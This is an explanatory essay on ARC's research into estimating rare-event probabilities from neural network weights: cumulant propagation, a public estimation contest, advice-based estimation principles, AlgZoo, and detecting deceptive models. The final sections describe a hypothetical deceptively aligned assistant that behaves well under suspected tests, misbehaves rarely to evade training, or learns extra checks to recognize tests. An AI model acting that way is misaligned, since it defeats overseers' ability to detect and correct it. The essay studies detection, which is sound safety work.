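The method, cumulant propagation, is a form of the layer-by-layer modeling that ARC had already proposed. It represents the activations at each layer by their cumulants up to some order K. The first three orders are

κ[Xᵢ] = E[Xᵢ] = μᵢ,
κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ] = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)],
κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ] = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)(Xₖ − μₖ)].

The first three orders of cumulants are the means, the covariances and a measure of lopsidedness. All cumulants of a Gaussian from the third order up are zero. Low orders should be enough for a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small contributions, which makes its distribution nearly Gaussian.

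When activations are multiplied by a weight matrix W, simple formulas give the new cumulants exactly. The means and covariances change as they do in moment matching, and each new third-order cumulant is a sum of the old third-order cumulants, each multiplied by three entries of W. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, with z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Then z₁ and z₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

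The activation function φ is harder because it isn't linear. Wu and colleagues write it as a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials chosen to suit a Gaussian with the neuron's mean μ and variance σ²:

φ(z) = Σₖ (1/k!) cₖ σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ).

The Hermite polynomials start with He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u and He₂(u) = u² − 1. The coefficient cₖ is the average of φ(Y)Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ) over that Gaussian, divided by σᵏ. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the expansion begins

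ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

Cutting off the Hermite series for ReLU at a given degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error on Gaussian inputs. This is an average-case approximation, and it gets worse in the tail. The quadratic gives 1.997 at z = 2, where the true value is 2, but 7.7 at z = 5, where the true value is 5.

If K is 2, the method treats the neurons' inputs as jointly Gaussian and is called covariance propagation. The covariance of two neurons after the activation function is then

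Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ≥₁ (1/k!) cₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ cₖ⁽ʲ⁾ Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ.

The algorithm keeps only the first term, so it multiplies the old covariance by each neuron's c₁. For a ReLU, c₁ is the probability that the neuron is active, which is one half in the example. The estimated covariance is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, compared with a true value of 0.18.

### Why a neuron paired with itself needs special treatment

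Keeping one term works much better in a wide network, where different neurons are only weakly correlated. The typical correlation is about 1/√n at width n, or 1/16 at width 256, so its higher powers are tiny. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, and its correlation with itself is always 1, so the higher powers don't shrink. The table applies the one-term formula to ReLUs whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1.

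| Covariance before the ReLU | True covariance after it | First term only | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 16% |
| 1/16 | 0.01594 | 0.01563 | 2% |
| 1 (a neuron with itself) | 0.341 | 0.250 | 27% |

Making the network wider doesn't reduce the last error. This error also carries over to the next layer without canceling, because each new variance adds up the old variances multiplied by squared weights, which are all positive. Errors in the covariances between different neurons partly cancel because they are multiplied by weights of random sign.

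Covariance propagation therefore calculates each variance exactly, from the Gaussian averages of φ(Y) and φ(Y)². The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues solve it by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarizes the cumulants of order K + 1, so with K = 1 the method tracks the means and the average variance. Without these two changes, the mean squared error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

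### What Wu and colleagues proved

At width 256 there are 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering. A "factorized" version of the algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller arrays. It gives the same answer and, when K is 3 or more, is faster by a factor proportional to n.

The two main theorems concern networks of fixed depth as the width n grows. They assume polynomial activation functions and weights drawn at random as above. The target error ε can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. O(·) means "at most a constant times", where the constant can depend on the depth but not on the width.

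| Method | Mean squared error | Time | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | O(ε²) | O(n²/ε²) | None |
| Cumulant propagation, basic | O(ε²) | O(n²/ε²) | None |
| Cumulant propagation, factorized | O(ε²) | O(n/ε²) | ε² = O(1/n²) |

The advantage comes from how quickly the error falls as K increases. Cumulants up to order K give a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, the factorized version takes time proportional to n³. Sampling takes about n⁵ to reach the same error, because it needs about n³ runs that each take time n². That is a speedup of n², but the theorem guarantees only n because a target slightly stricter than 1/n² already requires K = 3.

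The estimator calculates an average over inputs for a given network, but the theorem bounds its squared error only on average over random weights. An average squared error of 10⁻⁶ allows an error of 1 on one network in a million. It also ensures that at most 1% of networks have a squared error above 10⁻⁴, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones. Training picks out networks that random weights would almost never produce, so a trained network could easily be one with a large error.

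The theorem is also of little use for very small probabilities. Telling a probability of 10⁻⁹ from zero requires ε below 10⁻⁹, and so ε² below 10⁻¹⁸. At width 256, ignoring constants, that takes eighth-order cumulants and about 256⁸, or 2 × 10¹⁹, operations. The case for using the method on rare events therefore depends on experiments.

### How depth affects the comparison

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks. The theorems don't cover these because a ReLU isn't a polynomial, but they expect the proofs to extend. They measured the true averages with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations. The results below are for the factorized versions at width 256.

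| Hidden layers | Compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exact |
| 2 | Mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's once K reaches 4 |

Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth, but cumulant propagation adds approximation error at each layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth L would then double this bound at K = 1 and multiply it by 16 at K = 4. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse.

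Results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. When measured by running time instead of operation count, cumulant propagation was still ahead at two hidden layers but generally did worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this mostly to unoptimized code.

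### The tail test

To test small probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They drew 205 random networks of width 256, each with three ReLU layers before the threshold, to cover probabilities of different sizes. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs.

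With that many runs (N), sampling is worse than always estimating zero once the probability falls below 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At a probability 100 times lower, 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the event appears in only about 1% of sampling tests. Sampling's relative error is then about 1,000%, compared with 100% for always estimating zero. Cumulant propagation's relative error was under 30%. Sampling would need more than six million runs to match that, over 1,000 times the computation.

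Two stronger baselines used statistics estimated from the sampled runs. One estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input and assumed a Gaussian, much like Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference. The other also estimated the third cumulant. For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation did best, followed by the baseline with the sampled third cumulant, the Gaussian baseline, an estimate of zero, and plain sampling. So the third cumulant helps, and the weights give a better estimate of it than 5,695 runs do.

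A small third cumulant can matter a great deal in the tail. For a value Z with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the first correction to the Gaussian estimate is

P(Z > t) ≈ Q(t) + (κ₃/6)(t² − 1)p(t),

where Q(t) is the Gaussian tail probability and p(t) the Gaussian density. At t = 5, Q is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A third cumulant of 0.1 adds 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, which triples the estimate. A third cumulant of −0.1 subtracts the same amount and gives a negative "probability". Far enough into the tail, the correction is larger than the number it corrects, and a few cumulants no longer describe the distribution well.

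Cumulant propagation outperformed every baseline for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For much smaller probabilities, no method was significantly better than estimating zero.

This is better evidence that tail probabilities can be estimated from weights than Wu and Hilton's experiment with language models, because cumulant propagation uses every layer and no sampled runs. But the rare event's probability is unusually easy to estimate, because the event happens when a single, nearly Gaussian value is large, and its probability mostly follows from that value's mean, variance and third cumulant. A random network also has nothing like the hidden trigger that made the extrapolation methods fail.

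### Training on the estimate

Cumulant propagation produces an estimate that changes smoothly with the weights, so researchers can use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with "mechanistic distillation", in which a student network of width 8 learns to imitate a random teacher of width 16. Both had four hidden layers. If A is an output of the teacher and B the matching output of the student, the loss is the average squared difference,

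E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Everything on the right is a first- or second-order cumulant. Wu and colleagues treated the two networks as one large network whose halves receive the same input, and estimated these cumulants with K = 2. They then adjusted the student's weights to lower the estimated loss, without running either network on an input.

The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than one trained the ordinary way, on batches of 36 random inputs, for the same 256 steps. One possible reason is that the estimator has guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Another is that the estimate has a consistent bias, which can push every step in the same wrong direction, while errors from random batches tend to average out.

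ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why such training might be worthwhile even if it is no faster. An estimate derived from the weights could include the probability of a rare, very harmful event in the loss from the start, even if no sampled input would ever have triggered it. The distillation experiment didn't test this, because its loss included no such event.

### Many conditions at once

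A catastrophe may require several conditions to hold together, as in the earlier example with three rare conditions. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* studies problems of this kind, where the quantity of interest is the average over x of

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x).

If each factor is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability that all k conditions hold. The conditions c₁ to cₖ are chosen at random and given to the estimator as input. In one version, they are clauses like those in the three-clause formula. In a second, each condition is that a random weighted sum of Gaussian inputs isn't negative, so the average is the probability that all k neurons in a layer are active. A third version estimates the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s, which counts the ways to assign n workers to n jobs when each worker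 can do only some of them.

The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. Since the distribution of the remaining factors is known, ARC can calculate which features of the partial product are likely to affect the final average, and drop the rest. For clauses and neurons, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For permanents, it performs worse than sampling by a larger margin.

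These results, like the theorems about random networks, are averages over random conditions. The simplification drops whatever rarely affects the remaining factors, which works for typical conditions but could discard what matters for an unusual combination. ARC treats these problems as simple cases of its matching sampling principle, a conjecture that estimates from weights can do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation of the network. But an estimator that only matches sampling would need about as much computation as sampling to estimate a rare event.

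### A public contest on random networks

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on these methods. Contestants submit an algorithm that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the final layer. They may use any method, including sampling. According to the AIcrowd contest page, the organizers measure accuracy against a very large Monte Carlo sample and base the final ranking on unseen networks.

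ARC's motive for the contest is concern about models that behave well only when tested, but the contest scores estimates of mean activations, not of rare extreme values. If one input in a billion raised an activation by 1,000, the mean would change by only 10⁻⁶. Missing that event would add 10⁻¹² to the squared error, far less than the errors of about 10⁻⁸ that separate the best entries.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256 and the depth at 32, four times the depth in the warm-up round. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods at that depth tended to be variations of sampling.

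An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, or by 0.1 if that share is smaller, so lower scores are better. Three of the participants' own accounts allow a comparison between entries by the same participant or team: *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, and *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, which covers that team's two entries.

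| Account | Cumulant-based entry | Sampling-based entry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 23 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| Team Puffi | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 18 |

The sampling entries did more than draw random inputs. The first, for example, paired every input x with −x, so the inputs averaged exactly zero, and adjusted them to have exactly the right covariances. Team Puffi chose evenly spread inputs and then corrected the result with an estimate from the weights. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, reports that this correction reduced the error by 17.6%.

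In the first account, covariance propagation was about as accurate as 700 plain sampled runs, which take roughly the same amount of computation. jamesrahenry also found the two methods about equally accurate at this size when given equal computation. But the total computation allowed was enough for around 63,000 runs. Sampling can always use more computation by adding runs, whereas cumulant propagation has to move to a higher order. An earlier version of *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that including the third order improved accuracy 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold, and unstably, at depth 32.

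For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower (width 1,024 and depth 16) to help cumulant methods compete. This cut L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which reduced the third-order error by a factor of 512 if the conjectured error formula is right. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a participant's forum post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The Phase 2 figures below come from one entrant's account of the public leaderboard in September, before the final ranking.

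The result on that leaderboard was the opposite of Phase 1's. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked around tenth and scored about 200 times better than sampling. The published factorized algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget, and 504aldo started from a simpler version. The largest single reduction in computation, from 83% to 50% of the budget, came from rearranging the calculation without changing its result. Adding an approximate fourth cumulant then halved the error with almost no extra computation. Later changes, mainly compressing the third-order information from earlier layers and multiplying matrices with fewer operations, reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget with little loss of accuracy. The fourth-cumulant approximation relies on constants that 504aldo fitted to eight of the contest's public networks,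 all with random weights of the same kind.

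## Do weight-based estimates carry over to trained networks?

The contest and the theorems both concern networks with random weights. Cumulant propagation drops high-order cumulants because they are small in a wide random network, but training can make some of them large if that lowers the loss. Wu and colleagues don't expect the method to work well all the way through training.

Suppose a wide two-layer network has a random first layer, and training sets the second layer so that the output is close to the product of four inputs, x₁x₂x₃x₄. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the output has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, like a standard Gaussian, but its fourth cumulant is 78 and its sixth is 49,440. If the detector returns 1 when the output exceeds 6, an estimate based on the first three cumulants gives this a probability of about one in a billion. The true probability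 is at least one in 11,000, because the output exceeds 6 whenever all four inputs have absolute values above 1.57 and an even number of them are negative.

An estimator must account for the product to get this right. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. They think identifying the structured part will probably require a record of training.

### The matching sampling principle

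The Alignment Research Center calls such information advice, and its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how much advice could achieve. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ, with the catastrophe detector attached, so that its average output is the tail probability. In its simplest form, the principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has a piece of advice π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for any error tolerance ε:

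1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is about what 1/ε² runs of the network would take.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)], the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² runs.
3. G is mechanistic.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer extends the rule against generalizing from sampled runs so that it covers every part of a model. The estimator may still check individual inputs, even randomly chosen ones.

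Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. ARC's intuition is that a gap too large for chance has a cause, which can be described in the advice. One possible cause is that the circuit uses the same input in several places. For instance, (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) is true one time in eight, but treating the two parts as independent gives an estimate of one in sixteen.

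Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice then identifies those bits, and the estimator checks the settings itself. If it has time to check only 512, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, which is not a dramatic improvement. Cases like this are why the principle is stated only as matching sampling.

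### Why advice can't just state the answer

In this simple form the principle is trivial, because the advice could consist of the correct average and the estimator could copy it out. Alignment Research Center researchers fix this by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. Whoever writes the advice must do so before c is drawn at random, and the error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

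For the engineering assistant, c might be a company's standing instructions and x a project description. If c has 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible averages, too many to list in advice about as long as θ. The random networks of the previous section are the special case where c is the set of weights and θ is empty, so advice has nothing to describe.

The principle can't require the estimator to be accurate for every c, because a network might run c as a computer program. The estimator would then have to predict what any program does without advice about that program.

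The principle averages over contexts, so it gives no guarantee for any single question, such as how often the assistant causes a catastrophe under one company's instructions. An ARC researcher has suggested that a question that takes n bits to specify may need another n bits of advice.

For rare events, the error condition is weak even when there is only one context. With a budget of a million runs and a tail probability of 10⁻⁹, it allows a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. An estimate of zero satisfies the condition because its squared error is only 10⁻¹⁸, yet an assistant with this tail probability would cause about one catastrophe a day if it ran a billion times a day.

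ARC hopes for much more than this on trained networks. It reasons that an estimator that never generalizes from samples can match sampling only by using the network's structure, and that trained networks have a lot of structure. In the earlier example with three independent conditions, knowing the structure reduced the number of samples needed from 10¹⁸ to a few million. The argument is plausible, but the principle itself does not require the estimator to do better than sampling on a trained network.

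### Collecting advice during training

Good advice is little use if nobody can find it, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that sees the same seed, takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and produces the advice. E runs alongside T and adds to the explanation as training adds structure to the network. If E took as long as T, the cost of training would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe. According to Winer, ARC also follows training to get around obfuscation, which can defeat any efficient analysis of the finished weights alone.

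The estimator G doesn't have to be able to check the advice it gets from E. Suppose training consists of trying many random networks and keeping one that, by chance, fails unusually often. E can record this but can't give a short proof of it, so G has to accept the advice without proof. A version that required checkable advice would have to allow G |θ| times as much time, which is a billion times as much for a network with a billion parameters. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical.

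The error condition in this version averages over seeds as well as contexts, so a developer who releases a model from one training run would get no guarantee about that particular model.

### Networks with a trained second layer

The first serious work on trained networks by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concerns two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the second layer. ARC wants an estimator that works for any second layer when given advice, and then a way to extract that advice in linear time from a record of the training.

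Its approach is to approximate the network's output, before the last activation function, with a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of the degree-d terms go into a d-dimensional table, and a formula gives every cumulant of the output as an infinite sum over combinations of these tables. In the example above, the only nonzero coefficient is the one for x₁x₂x₃x₄, which gives the variance of 1 and the fourth cumulant of 78.

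The advice consists of the tables, which fit if 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, so competing with a million samples would require more than a million neurons. ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn the tables during training.

Adding up the infinite sum is harder. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is far larger than the input. Otherwise, the estimator has to identify and skip negligible combinations. ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on this in 2025, and warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key challenge.

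### Does every surprising behavior have an explanation?

All of this assumes that a trained network's behavior has an explanation that the advice can contain. ARC's confidence in this comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for a cause. A trained network's low loss is a coincidence of this sort, since a random network would almost never achieve it.

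The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a different string of 3n bits. Call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so the probability that none does would be about

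(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Special circuits exist, such as the one that flips every bit, but their structure explains why they are special.

The conjecture says that there is an efficient verifier that accepts every special circuit when given some reasonably short advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The verifier may wrongly accept the remaining 1%, so the advice doesn't have to amount to a proof. If the verifier had to reject 100% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of a certain broad kind has a short proof, and most computer scientists doubt that. ARC acknowledges that many of them think its weaker conjecture is false too, and says that a disproof might lead it to change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given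 one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a neural-network version of this conjecture. They first need random networks that behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't unless 0.399 is subtracted from it. If the values entering an unshifted ReLU layer are uncorrelated between two inputs, the values entering the next layer have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers.

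Dunbar and Aaronson state a conjecture about tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, without taking a position on whether it is true. They define a network as special if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every coordinate. As written, the conjecture is flawed because this property isn't rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is exactly one, and if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none. A verifier can't accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. Changing "every coordinate" to "the first n/2 coordinates" in the definition would make the property rare enough.

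Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts the general principle even within mathematics. According to the Hadamard conjecture, certain grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason without finding one. ARC must therefore hold that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

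### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks, to test whether anyone can find such explanations. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks. The best-studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

ARC judges an explanation by the mechanistic estimate it gives of the model's accuracy. In practice, the estimate's squared error should be no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. Surprise accounting is a stricter test, under which ARC considers a model fully understood if the explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model.

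| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Model's accuracy | ARC's estimate of the accuracy | Best network ARC built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling | 99% |

The smallest of these models can be explained almost completely. It compares two weighted inputs, and the weights that matter when the inputs are nearly equal match to within about one part in 2,048. The model therefore errs only in thin wedges around the line where the inputs are equal. About 1/(2π × 2,048) of inputs, or one in 13,000, fall in these wedges, which is very close to the measured error rate. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them from the near-equality of the weights. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization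 applied during training.

Checking the model one region at a time takes exponentially more work as sequences get longer. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and it says it "more-or-less" understands the result. For the 432-parameter model, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated.

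ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that gets 99% right, but it still can't derive the trained model's 95.3% accuracy from its weights. Sampling a thousand inputs takes about three million multiplications and measures that accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC would regard matching this from the weights as a major breakthrough, and has posed it as a public challenge. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered copies.

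Several readers have tried. One found that a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, closely fits four of the neurons, but called it far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Another noticed that the same ReLUs tend to stay active after a large input, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. This reader replied with a closer analysis of the linear steps when asked whether the observation could produce an accuracy estimate.

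A third reader reported an accuracy of 0.953019 computed from the weights, identical to the Monte Carlo result to six decimal places. The code is private, and such a close match is a reason for caution. Even a million random runs would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.0002, so an independent calculation should not agree with them so exactly. Both figures may have come from the same inputs.

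### Can anyone find the explanations?

Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 and gives its full plan roughly no chance of success. His main objection concerns facts that a model absorbs from its training data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history rather than anything in the network, so an explanation has to assume that fact. But if an explanation may also assume that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation will never expose a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi knew of no satisfactory way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

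A search for explanations could also use its limited computation on the wrong things. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. If the search is rewarded for finding deeper explanations, it may work on rediscovering Newton's theory before it gets to any deception.

One ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi was basically right about the first problem, since developers will train any realistic model on real data. Another, who returned to ARC in 2026, defended ARC more strongly, replying that it now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system and take only facts about the data as given. For example, an estimator for a chess program should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, and do it more accurately than by playing out games.

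The method would favor simple facts about the data, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method would have to derive it from something else. Unimportant details would no longer take up space in the advice, because the estimator would pick them up given more time to run. According to the reply, though, researchers would still have to choose which facts about the data to include.

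This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it requires far more of the explanations, as the same researcher acknowledges. It is also untested. Winer explains that Alignment Research Center (ARC) researchers would happily use samples to learn what users ask, because nobody has optimized the users' questions to fool them, whereas training may have optimized the model to do so. But ARC has spent very little time on real data so far. On converting structure into advice, Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

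Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising backup. The approach depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano thinks very likely, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a behavior, a similar search can explain it. Christiano puts the chance that the second holds below 50%, and the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

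AlgZoo is the most direct evidence on the second bet so far, and it is discouraging. Despite substantial effort, ARC's researchers could not explain a trained 432-parameter model well enough to match sampling. However, they worked largely by hand, while the bet is about an automated search that doesn't exist yet. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano expects a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

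## Would a tail estimate reveal a model that misbehaves deliberately but rarely?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use tail estimates to catch a model that hides harmful aims. It argues that a very rough estimate would be enough, far rougher than the accuracy estimate it still can't produce for AlgZoo's 432-parameter network.

ARC calls such a model deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned engineering assistant would give good advice whenever it suspected a test, and would suggest a doomsday device only when it believed somebody would build it. It might be extremely good at telling these situations apart, but it would probably make an occasional mistake and suggest the device during a test. A benign assistant could suggest a doomsday device only by accident, and ARC thinks catastrophic actions are too complex for that to happen nearly as often.

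As an invented example, suppose the deceptive assistant mistakes one test input in a trillion for a real opportunity, so its tail probability on D is 10⁻¹². Suppose the benign assistant's tail probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, roughly the chance of correctly guessing 133 coin flips in a row. A billion test runs would have only a 0.1% chance of exposing the deceptive assistant, but its tail probability is 10²⁸ times the benign assistant's. A developer who rejected every model with an estimate above 10⁻²⁶ would reject the deceptive assistant and accept the benign one, even if each estimate was ten trillion times too high or too low.

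An estimator that misses the deception entirely makes a bigger error. It would return 10⁻⁴⁰ for both assistants, which is 10²⁸ times too low for the deceptive one. Errors of about this size do happen, even without deception. Treating the rules of Sudoku as independent gave an estimate about 10²⁶ times too low. So a rough estimate is good enough only if it accounts for the mechanism behind the deception. ARC describes the task similarly. It wants to notice that a model might deliberately act catastrophically under some conditions, and doesn't need to know how often a benign model would do so by accident.

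ARC notes that a deceptive model could misbehave at random, without having to recognize tests. It could do so rarely enough to get through training but often enough to misbehave eventually, because models usually spend more time in use than in training. If it misbehaved at a rate of one in ten billion, a million training runs would almost certainly not expose it, but its tail probability would still be 10³⁰ times the benign model's.

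Some models might have harmful aims only occasionally. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asks whether most of the existential risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals or from AIs that only very rarely do. RohanS currently believes misaligned AI would pose a risk above 10% even if every model did roughly what its developers and users intended on the vast majority of inputs. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt attributes most of the risk to consistently misaligned AIs, but thinks rare lapses could make such AIs significantly more likely to arise. A model with rare lapses isn't trying to avoid detection, so its tail probability depends only on how often the inputs that trigger its lapses occur in D.

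### Training against the estimate

Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated tail probability, much as the student network in the distillation experiment learned from an estimated loss. ARC would let a red team, the people who search for inputs that make the model fail, choose a distribution instead of a single input. The training problem is then

min over M, max over D in F, of P̂_{x∼D}(C(M(x)) = 1),

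where P̂ is the estimate and F is a family of input distributions. The red team picks the D with the highest estimated risk, developers adjust the weights to lower that risk, and the two steps repeat. If every distribution in F puts all its weight on one input, the estimate is simply 1 or 0, and this is ordinary adversarial training. ARC's simplest example of a broader family is the set of all Gaussians.

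Importance sampling gains little from the broader family, because it still has to find a failing input. An estimate based on the model's structure could be positive without one. Hilton imagines three neurons, each of which checks one detail of a document, such as the president's name. If all three are active at once, the model does something catastrophic. Suppose they are active independently with probabilities a, b and c, and a catastrophe follows with probability h when all three are active. Then

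P̂ = a · b · c · h.

If a, b and c are each one in 1,000 and h is 1, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. Developers could reduce h through training without finding a document that activates all three neurons. They would need to add the logarithm of the estimate to the ordinary loss, since adding 10⁻⁹ itself would have practically no effect. Halving h lowers ln P̂ by 0.69, however rare the event is.

But training could also lower this estimate to 10⁻¹² by adding a fourth check that passes on one input in 1,000. The model would then be better at recognizing tests, and its plan would be intact. Developers would therefore have to keep training until the estimate was as low as a benign model's, and even then gradient descent might have found a change that makes the estimate wrongly low. The researcher who wrote ARC's proposal acknowledged in a forum discussion that it is hard to know whether estimates are reasonable,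 especially after training against them.

### What the detector has to catch

A benign rate as low as 10⁻⁴⁰ is possible only under a narrow definition of catastrophe. Language models without any hidden plan already give harmful answers to some questions far more often than that. The definition would also have to work on the broad input distributions that Hilton proposes, which include many strange inputs. Wu and Hilton note that the definition would have to be so demanding that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

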